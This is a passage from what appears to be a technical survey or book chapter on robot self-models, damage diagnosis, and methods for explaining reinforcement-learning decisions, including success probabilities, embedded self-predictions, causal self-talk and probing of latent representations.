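Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* dates the start of this research to 2006, when Hod Lipson's group had robots build stick-figure simulations of themselves. One robot, with four legs and eight motorised joints, made a movement, fitted 15 candidate models of its body to its tilt readings, and then chose a next movement for which the models' predictions differed as much as possible. Movements chosen this way identified the body more reliably than random ones did. After 16 movements, the robot used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it used the same procedure to detect that the leg was shorter and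 produce a new gait.

That robot did not learn everything from data, because its candidate bodies ran in a simulator that already contained the relevant physics (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *On the origins of self-modeling*). Later models replaced the simulator with a neural network. In a 2019 experiment described by Columbia Engineering, an arm with such a model succeeded in picking up objects and dropping them in a container 100% of the time when it could correct itself from feedback, and 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone.

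Many of these networks predicted only one feature, such as the position of the hand, which isn't enough in a crowded space. To reach a cup 0.65 m away, the original two-link arm has to bend its elbow by 44°, which puts the elbow 13 cm to one side of the straight line to the cup. A model that covers only the hand can't predict that the elbow will hit a box there.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* by training a network to estimate how far a point would be from the robot's surface at a given set of joint angles. An estimate of zero means that the surface would pass through the point. The model of the real arm was trained on 7,888 random poses recorded by five depth cameras, and was accurate to about one percent of the workspace. In simulation, a planning program used the model to look for paths around an obstacle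 in 100 tasks. It found 95 paths that the model predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of those paths did avoid the obstacle.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used one ordinary camera instead of five calibrated ones. Their paper, *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025. Their network estimates whether the robot's body fills a given point and whether that point is visible to the camera. The method multiplies the two estimates and adds up the products along each pixel's line of sight to predict a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between this and the robot's real silhouette. After training on video of random movements, an arm with four joints used the model to trace a spiral in the air and to steer around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied.

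*Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that the method depended on clean silhouettes against white backgrounds, and adds a step that removes noise and separates the robot from a cluttered scene. According to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), such methods also assume that the robot already knows which body in the picture is its own.

A humanoid working next to people can't assume that a body it sees is its own. In Chen, Gao and colleagues' *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a network learns to match the robot's joint readings to one of the bodies in view. The training needs no labels, because the joint readings fit one of the bodies in an image taken at the same moment but probably none in an image from another time. The network picked the right body in over 99.5% of test images, even when the other body belonged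 to an identical robot. The researchers then trained a body model on the outlines of the bodies the network picked. The robot used this model to plan its movements and got its hand within 10 cm of a target in 44 of 50 attempts.

The same study shows a body-model error that matters for explaining a robot's decisions. When the researchers swapped the robot's outline with the other body's in a small share of the training images, the model kept the robot's shape but added a faint "ghost" where the other body stood. A planner using such a model might reject a path because of a limb the robot doesn't have.

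### Finding the damage

If the two-link arm loses 10 cm of forearm, its hand will be 10 cm away from the predicted position in every posture. Comparing predictions with camera images can therefore reveal damage, and the pattern of errors can help identify it.

Chen and colleagues use their full-body model for both purposes. A program first compares the model's current error with its error before the damage, and a large increase means that the body has changed. The program then searches for the joint angles that make the model match the shape the cameras now record. When the researchers unplugged a motor, the best-fitting angle for that joint stayed near 90° whatever command the robot sent, which pointed to a broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the best-fitting angles agreed with the commands, so the program classified the problem as a change in the body's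 shape. About 50 new observations and eight minutes of further training brought the model up to date. The stick then counts as part of the robot's body by the test suggested earlier for tools, because the model that predicts the robot's reach includes the stick.

The diagnosis can be a sentence, such as "the second joint motor is broken", so a repairer knows where to look. But the researchers gave the program only two diagnoses to choose from, a broken motor and a changed shape, and left combinations of the two for future work.

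Hu, Lin and Lipson tested how their model handles damage by fitting the robot arm with a bent link. The arm's real silhouette no longer matched the one the model predicted, and further training on new images adapted the model to the bent shape. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, and the retrained model shows the new shape, but a person still has to compare the two shapes and name the fault.

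### Motors that move parts, and joints people can read

These models take joint angles as input, which is a problem for soft robots, many of which have no joints to measure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, avoid joint angles by learning a Jacobian for every point of the robot directly from an image:

δx = J(x, I) δu

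Here x is a point in space, I is the current camera image, and δu is a small change in the motor commands. *Nature* published the method, called Neural Jacobian Fields, in June 2025. To train it, the researchers recorded two to three hours of random movements with twelve cameras. The network takes one camera's image and the command as input, predicts how every point will move, and converts this into the motion expected in another camera's view. Training reduces the difference between this expected motion and the motion that the other camera recorded.

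After training, the method needs only one camera to control a robot. It controlled a soft air-powered hand, a soft wrist-like platform, a rigid hand with 16 joints and a cheap 3D-printed arm. On the rigid hand, the errors were under 3° per joint and under 4 mm at each fingertip. The network also learned which motor moves which part without labels. Colouring each part by the motor that moves it lets a person check this at a glance.

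A Jacobian covers only small movements, so it doesn't directly give the 0.7 m limit that explained why the robot refused the cup. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* adds that the model needs new training for every robot and has no touch or force sensing.

In one experiment, the researchers glued a rod with 350 g of weights to the soft platform, which made the platform tilt. Without retraining, it still came within about 7 mm of its target position. The controller may have achieved this without the self-model accounting for the weights, because it compares the camera image with the target about twelve times a second and can correct errors that the model fails to predict.

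The most readable recent body model comes from Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*. It describes each joint by a *screw axis*, which for a rotating joint is the line in space around which everything beyond that joint turns. To find an axis, the robot moves one joint while holding the others still, and an external camera records the position and orientation of a marker on the hand. Comparing two such records cancels out everything between the joint and the marker, so the axis follows from a formula. Forward kinematics is then a product of one motion per joint, in order from the base:

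T(q) = exp(ξ̂₁q₁) · exp(ξ̂₂q₂) · … · exp(ξ̂ₙqₙ)

Here q_j is the reading of joint j, and ξ̂_j is a matrix that holds the direction and position of the joint's axis. The Jacobian follows by differentiation. People still have to specify which joint connects to which, but they can compare every learned axis with the real machine, whereas the weights of a neural network have no physical counterpart.

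On a real arm with six joints, the model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the manufacturer's model after calibration. It was more accurate in 13 of the 15 poses tested. However, on the 12 targets the arm attempted with both models, its median reaching error was 6.0 mm with the learned model and 4.8 mm with the manufacturer's. The two models were used with different inverse kinematics programs, so this difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

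In the reaching test, the arm moved only if the solver found joint angles that, according to the model, would put the hand within 1 mm of the target. It did not move for one of the 15 targets with the learned model and for three with the manufacturer's. The arm could physically reach all 15, because the researchers had chosen the targets by moving the arm to them. Explaining that a target was "out of reach" would therefore have matched the calculation but been false about the arm, as in the last row of the table above.

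Chen and Tan also show that a body model can look right but be inaccurate. They compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in their joint axes, which came from images alone in one model and from measurements of the hand in the other. The two models produced images of similar quality, but the average error in the predicted hand position was 34.19 mm with the image-based axes and 2.49 mm with the measured ones. The solver's reported error was about 0.03 mm for both models. That figure measures only how closely the solver reached its targets according to the model, so presenting it as the robot's accuracy in an explanation would be badly misleading.

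### A body apart from its tasks

Ordinary reinforcement learning mixes what a robot can do with what its designers want it to do. A walking policy contains information about the robot's legs, but that information is hard to extract and reuse for jumping. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a self-model separates the "self" from everything else, and they tested whether this separation helps.

The researchers recorded random movements of six simulated robots with different numbers of joints. The recordings included joint positions and speeds and the body's velocity and tilt, but no information about a target. A network, the self-model, learned to predict the next state from the current state and the command. They then trained a policy on the self-model's predictions instead of in the simulator, with a reward for moving forward. For jumping, they changed the reward and trained a new policy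 with the same self-model, without recording new movements.

Given 1,000 recorded states, the advantage of training inside the self-model over ordinary reinforcement learning grew with the number of joints (R² = 0.9). Six robots are too few to establish a law, but a test on a real four-legged robot with 12 joints was consistent with the trend. With 6,000 recorded states, the robot walked using the policy trained inside the self-model but never walked using the one trained without it.

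This self-model does not fully separate the robot from its environment. The ground affects how the legs move, as on the wet ramp, and the model does not represent the ground separately. The same is true of the egocentric self-model mentioned earlier, which a 12-joint legged robot learned from a single first-person camera, according to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*. That model needed no information about the task, but it includes friction only implicitly.

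### Whether the decision used the model

A robot's model of its body explains a decision only if the policy plans with the model or was trained using the model as a simulator, and the explanation differs between the two cases.

If the robot plans with the model, changing the model can change the next action. Chen and Tan's experiment with the two sets of joint axes demonstrates this, although they ran it to compare accuracy. They tested both models with the same solver and the same 200 targets, and carried out the resulting joint commands in simulation. The hand ended up an average of 2.28 mm from the target with the measured axes and 7.64 mm with the image-based axes, which did worse on every target. Since only the axes differed, the commands must have depended on them. Reading the code can reveal such a dependence in a solver that engineers wrote, but an experiment like this may be the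 only way to find it in a neural network.

The walking policies of Kwiatkowski and colleagues are different because they don't use the self-model after training. Suppose a robot arm's policy learned to pick up cups in a self-model with a reach of 0.7 m. If someone shortens the forearm and the robot updates the model to 0.6 m without retraining the policy, the arm will still reach for a cup at 0.65 m, even though the updated model puts it out of reach. The old model explains this behavior because the policy learned it there, while the updated model has no effect on what the arm does. Testing this explanation requires retraining the policy in a changed model, as Finkelstein and colleagues did with changed environments.

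Some robots adapt to damage without a body model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling from *control adaptation*, in which the robot searches directly for a policy that works after the damage. An engineer could later fit a body model to such a robot, and it might predict the robot's limp very well. But the model would be an observer's, so it would be false to say that the robot limps because its own model has a shorter left leg.

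Large pretrained models make the question harder because they can receive information about the body without using it. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a system called KnowBody to connect a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to a robot arm. The system keeps three kinds of information. The body model describes the geometry of the arm and fingers and how the camera's view shifts when the arm moves. The working state describes the present scene, including whatever the gripper is holding. The store of experience records the results of earlier actions and the conditions under which they occurred.

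When a robot holds a marker, the length of its fingers belongs to the body model, while the distance from the grip to the marker's tip belongs to the working state. The stores are separate because picking the marker up differently changes only the working state. Experience also depends on the body model. If a finger turns out to be 5 mm longer than the body model specified, a push that the system recorded at 8 mm from an object took place at 3 mm. KnowBody therefore recalculates any lesson that depended on the old length and withholds it until new evidence confirms it. An explanation that cites past experience would need the same correction.

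Over 16 attempts at placing a toy duck, pushing an apple, writing a digit and pouring water, the robot succeeded 12 times with KnowBody and 4 times with the same language model in an ordinary agent program. The whole system differs between the two conditions, including how it records and checks results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the body model. It also doesn't show that any particular answer from the body model changed a decision. Testing that would require changing the answer, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the language model chose another movement.

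The link is certain in one case. Before the arm moves, a separate program repeats the checks on joint limits, workspace and collisions between parts of the robot, and it can block the movement even if the language model has selected it. When it does, the failed check is the reason the arm stayed still.

### From a failed query to a sentence

Most of this research doesn't produce explanations, though its results could be used in them. Neural Jacobian Fields and the analytic self-model output motions and joint axes for a controller, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues' self-model outputs states for training a policy. The full-body model comes closest to producing output for people, since it can display the robot's current model of its own body and identify a broken motor. But this describes only the body's condition, and someone would still have to connect the broken motor to the robot's refusal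 of the cup.

Robot planning programs already make part of this connection. In *Learning and Reasoning with Action-Related Places for Robust Mobile Manipulation* (2014), a robot uses a map of its arm's reach to rule out standing where it couldn't grasp a cup. Engineers supplied the map, but a robot could use a learned body model instead. For a robot on wheels, this adds a third possible reason for not doing something, which is that it was standing in the wrong place.

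*PhysVLM* (2025) gives a vision-language model an image that marks the regions the robot can reach, so that the model can account for reach when answering questions. KnowBody reports separately whether the arm can reach the end of a movement and whether it can get there along a continuous path, and identifies the stage at which the path fails. It returns "unknown" when it lacks evidence. This output would make a good basis for an explanation, but it goes to a language model rather than a person.

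*LLM3* (2024) comes closest to sorting reasons into environment and self. In its system, a language model proposes actions and a motion planner checks them. A planner normally reports only that it found no path. *LLM3* adds checks that describe the failure as either a collision or an unreachable target, so that the language model can propose something better. A person could use the same message to decide whether to move the obstacle or, if the target is unreachable, to move the target or use a longer arm.

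The two labels can both apply to the same failure. If the cup is again 0.65 m from the original arm, with a box on each side where the bent elbow would have to go, the planner reports a collision. It is true that the boxes are in the way, and equally true that the forearm is 5 cm too long, because an arm with a forearm of 0.25 m instead of 0.3 m could reach the cup by stretching out straight between the boxes.

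## Explaining a choice by what the robot expects of itself

A robot arm that can reach a cup may still drop it on the way to the table, depending on what its policy does along the way. A robot that can predict the results of its own behaviour for each available action can explain a choice by comparing those predictions.

### The chance of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) justify a robot's action by its estimated chance of completing the task. A robot that turns left might cite a 73.6% chance of reaching its goal instead of an action-value of −0.181, which would mean nothing to most people. The paper gives three ways to estimate this chance.

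The *memory-based* method records every action in training. For each state s and action a, it calculates the fraction of times the robot took a in s that were part of a successful episode. The record keeps growing, and the method doesn't work with camera images, which almost never repeat exactly.

The *learning-based* method needs only one extra number for each state and action, and updates it much as Q-learning updates an action-value:

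P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. There is no discount factor, so a slow success counts as much as a quick one.

The *introspection-based* method calculates the figure from the action-value itself. If the only reward is R, and it lies n steps away, discounting shrinks it to about Rγⁿ, so the ratio Q/R reveals the distance n. A logarithm turns this distance into a percentage:

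P ≈ (1 − σ) · [ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1 ]

The engineers supply σ, the level of randomness in the robot's moves. The method replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.

This figure measures distance. With γ = 0.9, as in the navigation experiments, and no randomness, each extra step lowers it by 2.3 percentage points, however safe the step is. A robot that never fails gets 77% if it needs ten steps and zero if it needs 44. The figure also rises and falls with Q, so readers cannot tell from it that the robot accepted a lower chance of success to save time.

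Cruz and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot that had to cross a six-room floor to reach a table. A wrong turn in any of the four middle rooms took it off the floor and ended the attempt. They trained 20 robots for 300 episodes each and used the memory-based estimates as the standard. As a control, they added random noise to those estimates.

| Mean squared difference from the memory-based estimate | Reliable moves | 10% randomness |
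|---|---|---|
| Learning-based | 0.011–0.018 | 0.015–0.017 |
| Introspection-based | 0.007–0.010 | 0.005–0.007 |
| Memory-based with added noise | 0.019–0.025 | 0.017–0.027 |

The typical gap was 10 to 13 percentage points for the learning-based method and 7 to 10 for the introspection-based one. All three methods' estimates rose and fell together during training, but the learning-based figures were sometimes hardly closer to the standard than the noisy ones. The introspection-based figures came closest, probably because every route was only a few rooms long, so distance had little effect. The standard is also flawed because it counts failures from early training that the finished robot would no longer make.

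The robot could reach the table by two symmetrical routes, left or right. After 50 episodes with reliable moves, the memory-based estimate of its chance of success was 70% for going right and 48% for going left. In the experiment with randomness, it was 51% for right and 69% for left. By the end of training, the two routes had nearly equal estimates in both experiments. The early preferences came from the route the robots had happened to practise more, so the explanation "right has the better chance" described the robot's experience rather than the rooms.

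In the learning-based method, the robot uses action-values to choose an action and probabilities only to explain it. Changing a probability would not change the action, so the probability still wasn't the robot's reason for going right.

Cruz and colleagues also trained an arm to sort six objects using camera images. Only the introspection-based method was practical for this task, and it estimated a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and a 38% chance for moving left. These figures are hard to take literally, because the formula assumes a single reward at the end and this arm received one for every object it sorted.

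People still rate such explanations as useful. For *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate the usefulness of explanations from 0 to 10, and analysed the answers of 183 participants. The 84 who knew least about machine learning gave explanations based on probabilities an average of 7.56, and those based on action-values 1.94. The 22 self-described experts gave them 8.36 and 7.33. Non-experts slightly preferred explanations that compared the probabilities of two actions (7.88 against 7.25), while experts slightly preferred a single probability (8.58 against 8.15). Participants judged only how useful the explanations seemed, so a made-up probability might have scored just as well.

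Comparisons also take effort to follow. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations of how it differs from a known policy. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were as short as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

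### Making the prediction part of the decision

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build an agent whose predictions do affect its choices, because it can value an action only by predicting its own future. The designers first choose features that people understand, such as distance travelled or energy used. For each action, a network predicts how much of each feature the agent will accumulate if it takes that action and then follows its own policy:

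Q_F(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ F(s_t, a_t) ]

F is the list of features. A second network, C, combines the predictions into an action-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Suppose a walking robot chooses between a slow and a fast gait, and C is the formula Q = distance − 0.5 · energy − 10 · falls.

| | Distance | Energy | Falls | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gait | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 2 |
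| Fast gait | 6 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the slow gait's lead | −1 | +0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |

The robot chooses the slow gait, which leads by 1.5. It expects this gait to cover less ground, which subtracts 1, but also to save energy, which adds 0.5, and to cause fewer falls, which adds 2. These contributions sum exactly to the lead, a property that Lin and colleagues call *soundness*.

With dozens of features, the full list would be too long for most people. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. A program finds this set by adding up the advantages, from largest to smallest, until their total exceeds that of the disadvantages. Here it stops after one, because the avoided falls (+2) outweigh the lost distance (−1). The explanation is that the robot chose the slow gait because it expected to fall less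 often.

Fixed weights don't work if C is non-linear. Suppose the penalty for falls is 25 · falls² instead of 10 · falls. The penalty then increases at a rate of 50 · falls, which is 15 for the fast gait and 5 for the slow one. Lin and colleagues handle this with integrated gradients, using the rejected action as the baseline. The average rate between the two gaits is 10, and multiplying this by the difference of 0.2 falls gives +2 again. Choosing a baseline is awkward when scoring sensor readings, but it is easy here because the user's question specifies the rejected action.

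In the linear case, the short explanation also lets us predict that the robot would still choose the slow gait, by a margin of 1, if the gaits used equal energy. With a non-linear C, that prediction could be wrong, because the penalty for a fall might depend on how much energy the robot has used.

Training such an agent is circular, since the predictions describe the policy and the policy depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues therefore have the agent learn from a copy of its networks that they hold fixed for many updates at a time. For a version that uses tables instead of networks, they prove that the policy becomes optimal and the predictions become arbitrarily accurate. The proof requires that the features carry enough information and that the copy stays fixed for long enough each time.

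Requiring the agents to produce explanations did little harm to their performance. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart, they did as well as standard agents. In Tug of War, a strategy game in which players buy units to attack along two lanes, an agent with 17 named features won nearly every game against its training opponent. A network of the same shape that had to find its own 17 features consistently failed to learn.

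The most useful explanations exposed mistakes. A CartPole agent near the right end of the track pushed the cart left, and the explanation correctly attributed the push to the cart's position. When the researchers mirrored the scene, the agent pushed left again, towards the nearer edge, and the explanation attributed the push to the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was. In Tug of War, an agent facing a new opponent spent almost nothing on defending its bottom lane and lost. According to the explanation, the agent had expected to gain more from damaging the enemy in the top lane than from defending the bottom. The opponent it trained against had never beaten it by attacking the bottom lane.

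These examples show what an engineer can learn from the explanations, but Lin and colleagues left user studies for later.

A total also doesn't show when things will happen. An expected 0.3 falls could mean a risk in the first second or a risk spread over the whole walk. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) predict the outcome separately for each future step. On the wet ramp, this could show the 30-in-100 risk of a fall as 1.5 in 100 for each of the 20 seconds. The method learns each prediction directly instead of running a world model forward, because small errors accumulate over many steps. The policy doesn't use these predictions, so they describe an action's expected consequences but don't cause the choice.

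### Messages the agent has to act on

Many neural networks contain information that they don't use. Researchers can train a *decoder* to turn a network's internal numbers into a readable statement, such as "the parcel is in the next room", but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) train an agent to act on such statements.

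Feeding the statement back into the agent as an input changes very little by itself, because the agent's memory already contains everything in the statement and the agent can ignore it. Roy and colleagues therefore reset the memory during training to its state at the start of the episode, but let the agent keep its latest statement. That statement is then the agent's only access to what it has learned since the episode began.

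Three ways of teaching the agent to use the note were tried. In the first, the agent carries on after the reset and learns from the rewards it earns. The other two use recordings of past behaviour. *Policy distillation* trains the reset agent to act as it would have with its memory intact, and *memory reconstruction* trains it to recover the lost memory from the note.

The test was a simulated search in a building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing an identical duck. Every duck had a made-up name that the agent could read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. An instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" told the agent which duck to touch. The agent then returned to the centre and received a new instruction, so remembering where each duck was helped. The names had a 10% chance of being shuffled between searches. The messages gave the agent's belief about the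 ducks' locations, either as a set of codes for all four or as a sentence about the one it was looking for.

Roy and colleagues distinguish two standards of faithfulness. A message is *correlationally* faithful if the agent's behaviour matches it, and *causally* faithful if replacing the message changes the behaviour to match the replacement. They tested causal faithfulness by inserting a message that gave a random room as the requested duck's location and checking whether the agent went there.

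The ordinary decoder matched the agent's next destination about as well as the new method did, so anyone who only watched the agent would have found both convincing. Replacing the ordinary decoder's message could have no effect, because nothing connected it to the action. Feeding the message back had a tiny effect. With coded messages, all three forms of self-talk made the agent much more likely to follow the inserted message. With sentences, which worked less well, learning from rewards had the largest effect and policy distillation a moderate one, while memory reconstruction either disrupted learning or achieved little.

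In this test, Roy and colleagues had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a message, so the results show only that the message controls an agent that remembers nothing else. An agent with its memory intact might rely mainly on that memory. The message must also contain everything that matters for the next decision, which is feasible for four ducks but not for a busy warehouse. Roy and colleagues suggest resetting the memory to later points in the episode, which would teach the agent to combine a message with what it remembers.

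The same question now arises for vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Some write out their reasoning before they act. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests whether that text affects what the robot does. The researchers swapped an object's name in the instruction, which made a simulated robot fail more often. They then kept the faulty instruction but replaced the robot's reasoning with the text it wrote for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, so the text helped cause the robot's movements. Corrupting the text did the most harm in tasks whose goal was clear only from the language.

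A robot's written reasoning can affect its behaviour and still describe its decision badly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. When people evaluated a self-driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with better driving. Gammelli and Pavone then rewarded a policy for reasoning that was coherent and matched what it observed. The policy was 1.6 times as responsive to rare altered scenarios as a leading policy. This result is encouraging but indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the reward depended on the quality of the text, not on whether the text caused the action.

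### Under what conditions it succeeds

A person deciding whether to send out a robot may care more about when it tends to fail than about any one choice it makes. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, summarise many runs as a readable decision tree.

The agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid, collects up to three fuel pods and tries to reach a goal before a pursuer catches it. It plans with a world model that predicts where it and the pursuer will be next. The model can also generate imagined runs. A program picks a random starting position, then repeatedly lets the agent choose an action and samples the next positions from the model until the episode ends. This requires no real runs, so an engineer could look for dangerous conditions before sending the robot anywhere.

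For every state, another program calculates 132 features, mostly positions, distances and comparisons between distances. One tree uses the features of the starting state to predict whether the agent will succeed. Another predicts what the agent is currently heading for. It includes the rule that the agent makes straight for the goal when the goal is closer to it than the fuel pod nearest the goal. The researchers tested trees from real and imagined runs on the same real data:

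| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, from real runs | 86.9% | 65.9% |
| Success or failure, from imagined runs | 85.9% | 63.1% |
| Current aim, from real runs | 78.4% | 43.6% |
| Current aim, from imagined runs | 75.5% | 37.8% |

The imagined runs were almost as good as the real ones, but both scored much lower on *balanced accuracy* (right-hand column), which averages the share of correct answers for each outcome so that common outcomes don't dominate. Always guessing the same one of two outcomes would score 50%. If the tree from real runs recognised 97% of the more common outcome, for example, it would recognise only about 35% of the rarer one. If failures are rare, a tree that is right 87% of the time would give a user little warning of them.

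The trees from real and imagined runs also have different conditions near the top, though they are similarly accurate. The agent plans with the world model, so the tree from imagined runs is closer to what the agent expects of itself, while the tree from real runs is closer to what it does. Acharya and colleagues suggest that differences between the trees could reveal where the world model is wrong. Neither tree is part of the policy, so both describe patterns in its behaviour without showing what caused them.

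### Remembering where rewards came from

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the sources of reward and penalty apart by training an *influence predictor* for each one alongside the policy:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_a′ U_c(s′, a′)

Here c is one source, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, and r_c is the reward or penalty from that source alone. The bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so the predictor measures how strong an influence is, but not whether it is good or bad.

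When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, a simulator runs both routes. A program then averages each influence along each route and describes the differences in a sentence, for instance that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles and going up feels safer. Singh and colleagues instead show a changed state in which the agent would have taken the route the user asked about.

"Dangerous" here describes how close a hazard is, not how likely the agent is to come to harm. Because of the max in the formula, the scores are calculated as if the agent will head for the source, even if the source is a hazard. The researchers used γ = 0.5 in their grid world, so a hazard with a penalty of 1 scores 1 if the next move leads into it, 0.5 if it is two moves away and 0.25 if it is three. An agent that would never touch the hazard gets the same scores.

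Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent would go up or down to reach a goal among coloured shapes. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed most participants an explanation. They counted how many people predicted both of the next two rounds correctly:

| Explanation | Both correct | Found it useful |
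|---|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% |
| Average action-values | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% |
| Heat map of values | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | – |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Participants rated the new explanations highest on every quality except trust. These explanations had an advantage in the comparison because they named the dangerous colour, while the action-values and heat maps did not. Telling people which colour to avoid might have worked just as well.

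The predictors don't control the agent, so the researchers checked how well they matched it. Choosing the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1, and to over 90% at higher thresholds. In a more complex game, with 15 predictors for things like collecting iron or losing health, their combined values differed from the agent's by an average of 3.13% over nine runs. Even a difference this small can lead to a different choice of action when the options are nearly equal.

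### Where self-prediction fails

A robot learns to predict its future from the situations it met in training, and its predictions may be useless in others. The Tug of War agent lost because it had never met that attack. A change in the robot's body can also make its predictions useless. If someone shortens one of a walking robot's legs, the robot still expects 0.1 falls from the slow gait, a figure it learned with the old leg. A camera can help to update a body model within minutes, but the robot has to walk more to learn how often it falls with the new leg.

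Predictions can also be weak when a choice matters most. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a robot policy that outputs an action and predicts the joint readings, camera images and future reward that will follow. These predictions could help explain the action. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions help the policy choose. At each of 48 decision points in simulated household tasks, they had the policy generate 16 possible actions, then carried out each one to see how the task ended. Choosing at random succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing with knowledge of the outcomes succeeded 79.2%.

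At 42 of those points, all 16 actions led to the same result, so an explanation that credited the robot's success to its choice of action would have been misleading. In a separate test on 24 tasks, picking the best of four actions by predicted reward succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for carrying out a single generated action, a difference too small to establish a gain. A robot that chooses this way can truthfully cite the higher predicted reward as its reason, but that doesn't show the action was more likely to work. If the robot generates only one action, the predicted reward isn't a reason for choosing it.

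Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *V-VLAPS* when they added a predictor of future reward to a planner for vision-language-action policies. At the standard search length, the planner did no better overall with the predictor than without it. In many of the hard cases where the planner failed, the predicted values of the options were too close together to guide the search.

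The choice of features also limits explanations. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent could learn well with a single feature equal to the reward, but the explanation for its choice would then be that the action had the highest expected reward. For more informative features, someone has to decide in advance what will matter. Roy and colleagues likewise had to supply the true locations of the ducks to teach the agent what its messages meant.

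Suppose the delivery robot that treats lamplight as water used embedded self-predictions, with distance, energy and falls as its features. On a dry evening with the lamps on, it would take the detour and explain that it expected more falls on the ramp. Unlike the text module's story about slippery water, this explanation would be faithful, because the expected falls lowered the ramp's value. It would also show an engineer that the robot's risk estimate was wrong. But it couldn't mention the lamps, because they aren't among the features, so the engineer would still have to find out what had raised the estimate.

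## Reading body and surroundings inside the network

The engineer can look for the answer inside the network. A policy turns the camera image into a motor command by computing layers of intermediate numbers, and some of these must differ between an evening with the lamps on and one with the lamps off. Attribution scores the raw inputs, whereas the methods below examine these intermediate numbers, called latent representations, even in policies that were not designed to produce explanations.

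### Probes

A *probe* is a simple model that predicts a known quantity from the latent representation. Researchers record the network's numbers h at many moments, note the true value y of some quantity at each, and fit weights w and a constant b:

y ≈ w · h + b

If the formula also works on new recordings, the quantity is *decodable*. The quantity can describe the surroundings, such as the slope of the ground, or the body, such as the speed of a joint.

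Like the decoders described earlier, probes can find information that the policy does not use. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, probed an untrained copy of a robot policy. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. In the part of the untrained copy that takes in the camera image, probes still recognised facts about a cooking task with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.998 after training. They could do so because the copy received the image and the joint readings, and its random weights had not destroyed the information in them.

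A probe can also detect the wrong feature. The delivery robot encountered rain mostly when the yard lamps were on, so a probe for water could score well on its training data by detecting the lamps instead. Only recordings from dry evenings and wet mornings would reveal the mistake.

To find out whether a network uses some information, one can remove it and see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models and found that a high probe score didn't mean the model used the property for its main task. In the simplest version, with w scaled to length one, the new representation is

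h̃ = h − (w · h) w

After the removal, the probe gives the same answer for every input. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds two checks. Removing the information should hurt performance more than removing an equal amount of random information, and putting it back should restore most of the performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that even then, removal rarely affects only the intended information, and accidental damage to other information can look like evidence that the network uses what was removed.

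*Activation patching* copies numbers recorded in one situation into a network facing another, to test whether those numbers are enough to produce the behaviour seen in the first situation.

### Ground the robot has felt but not seen

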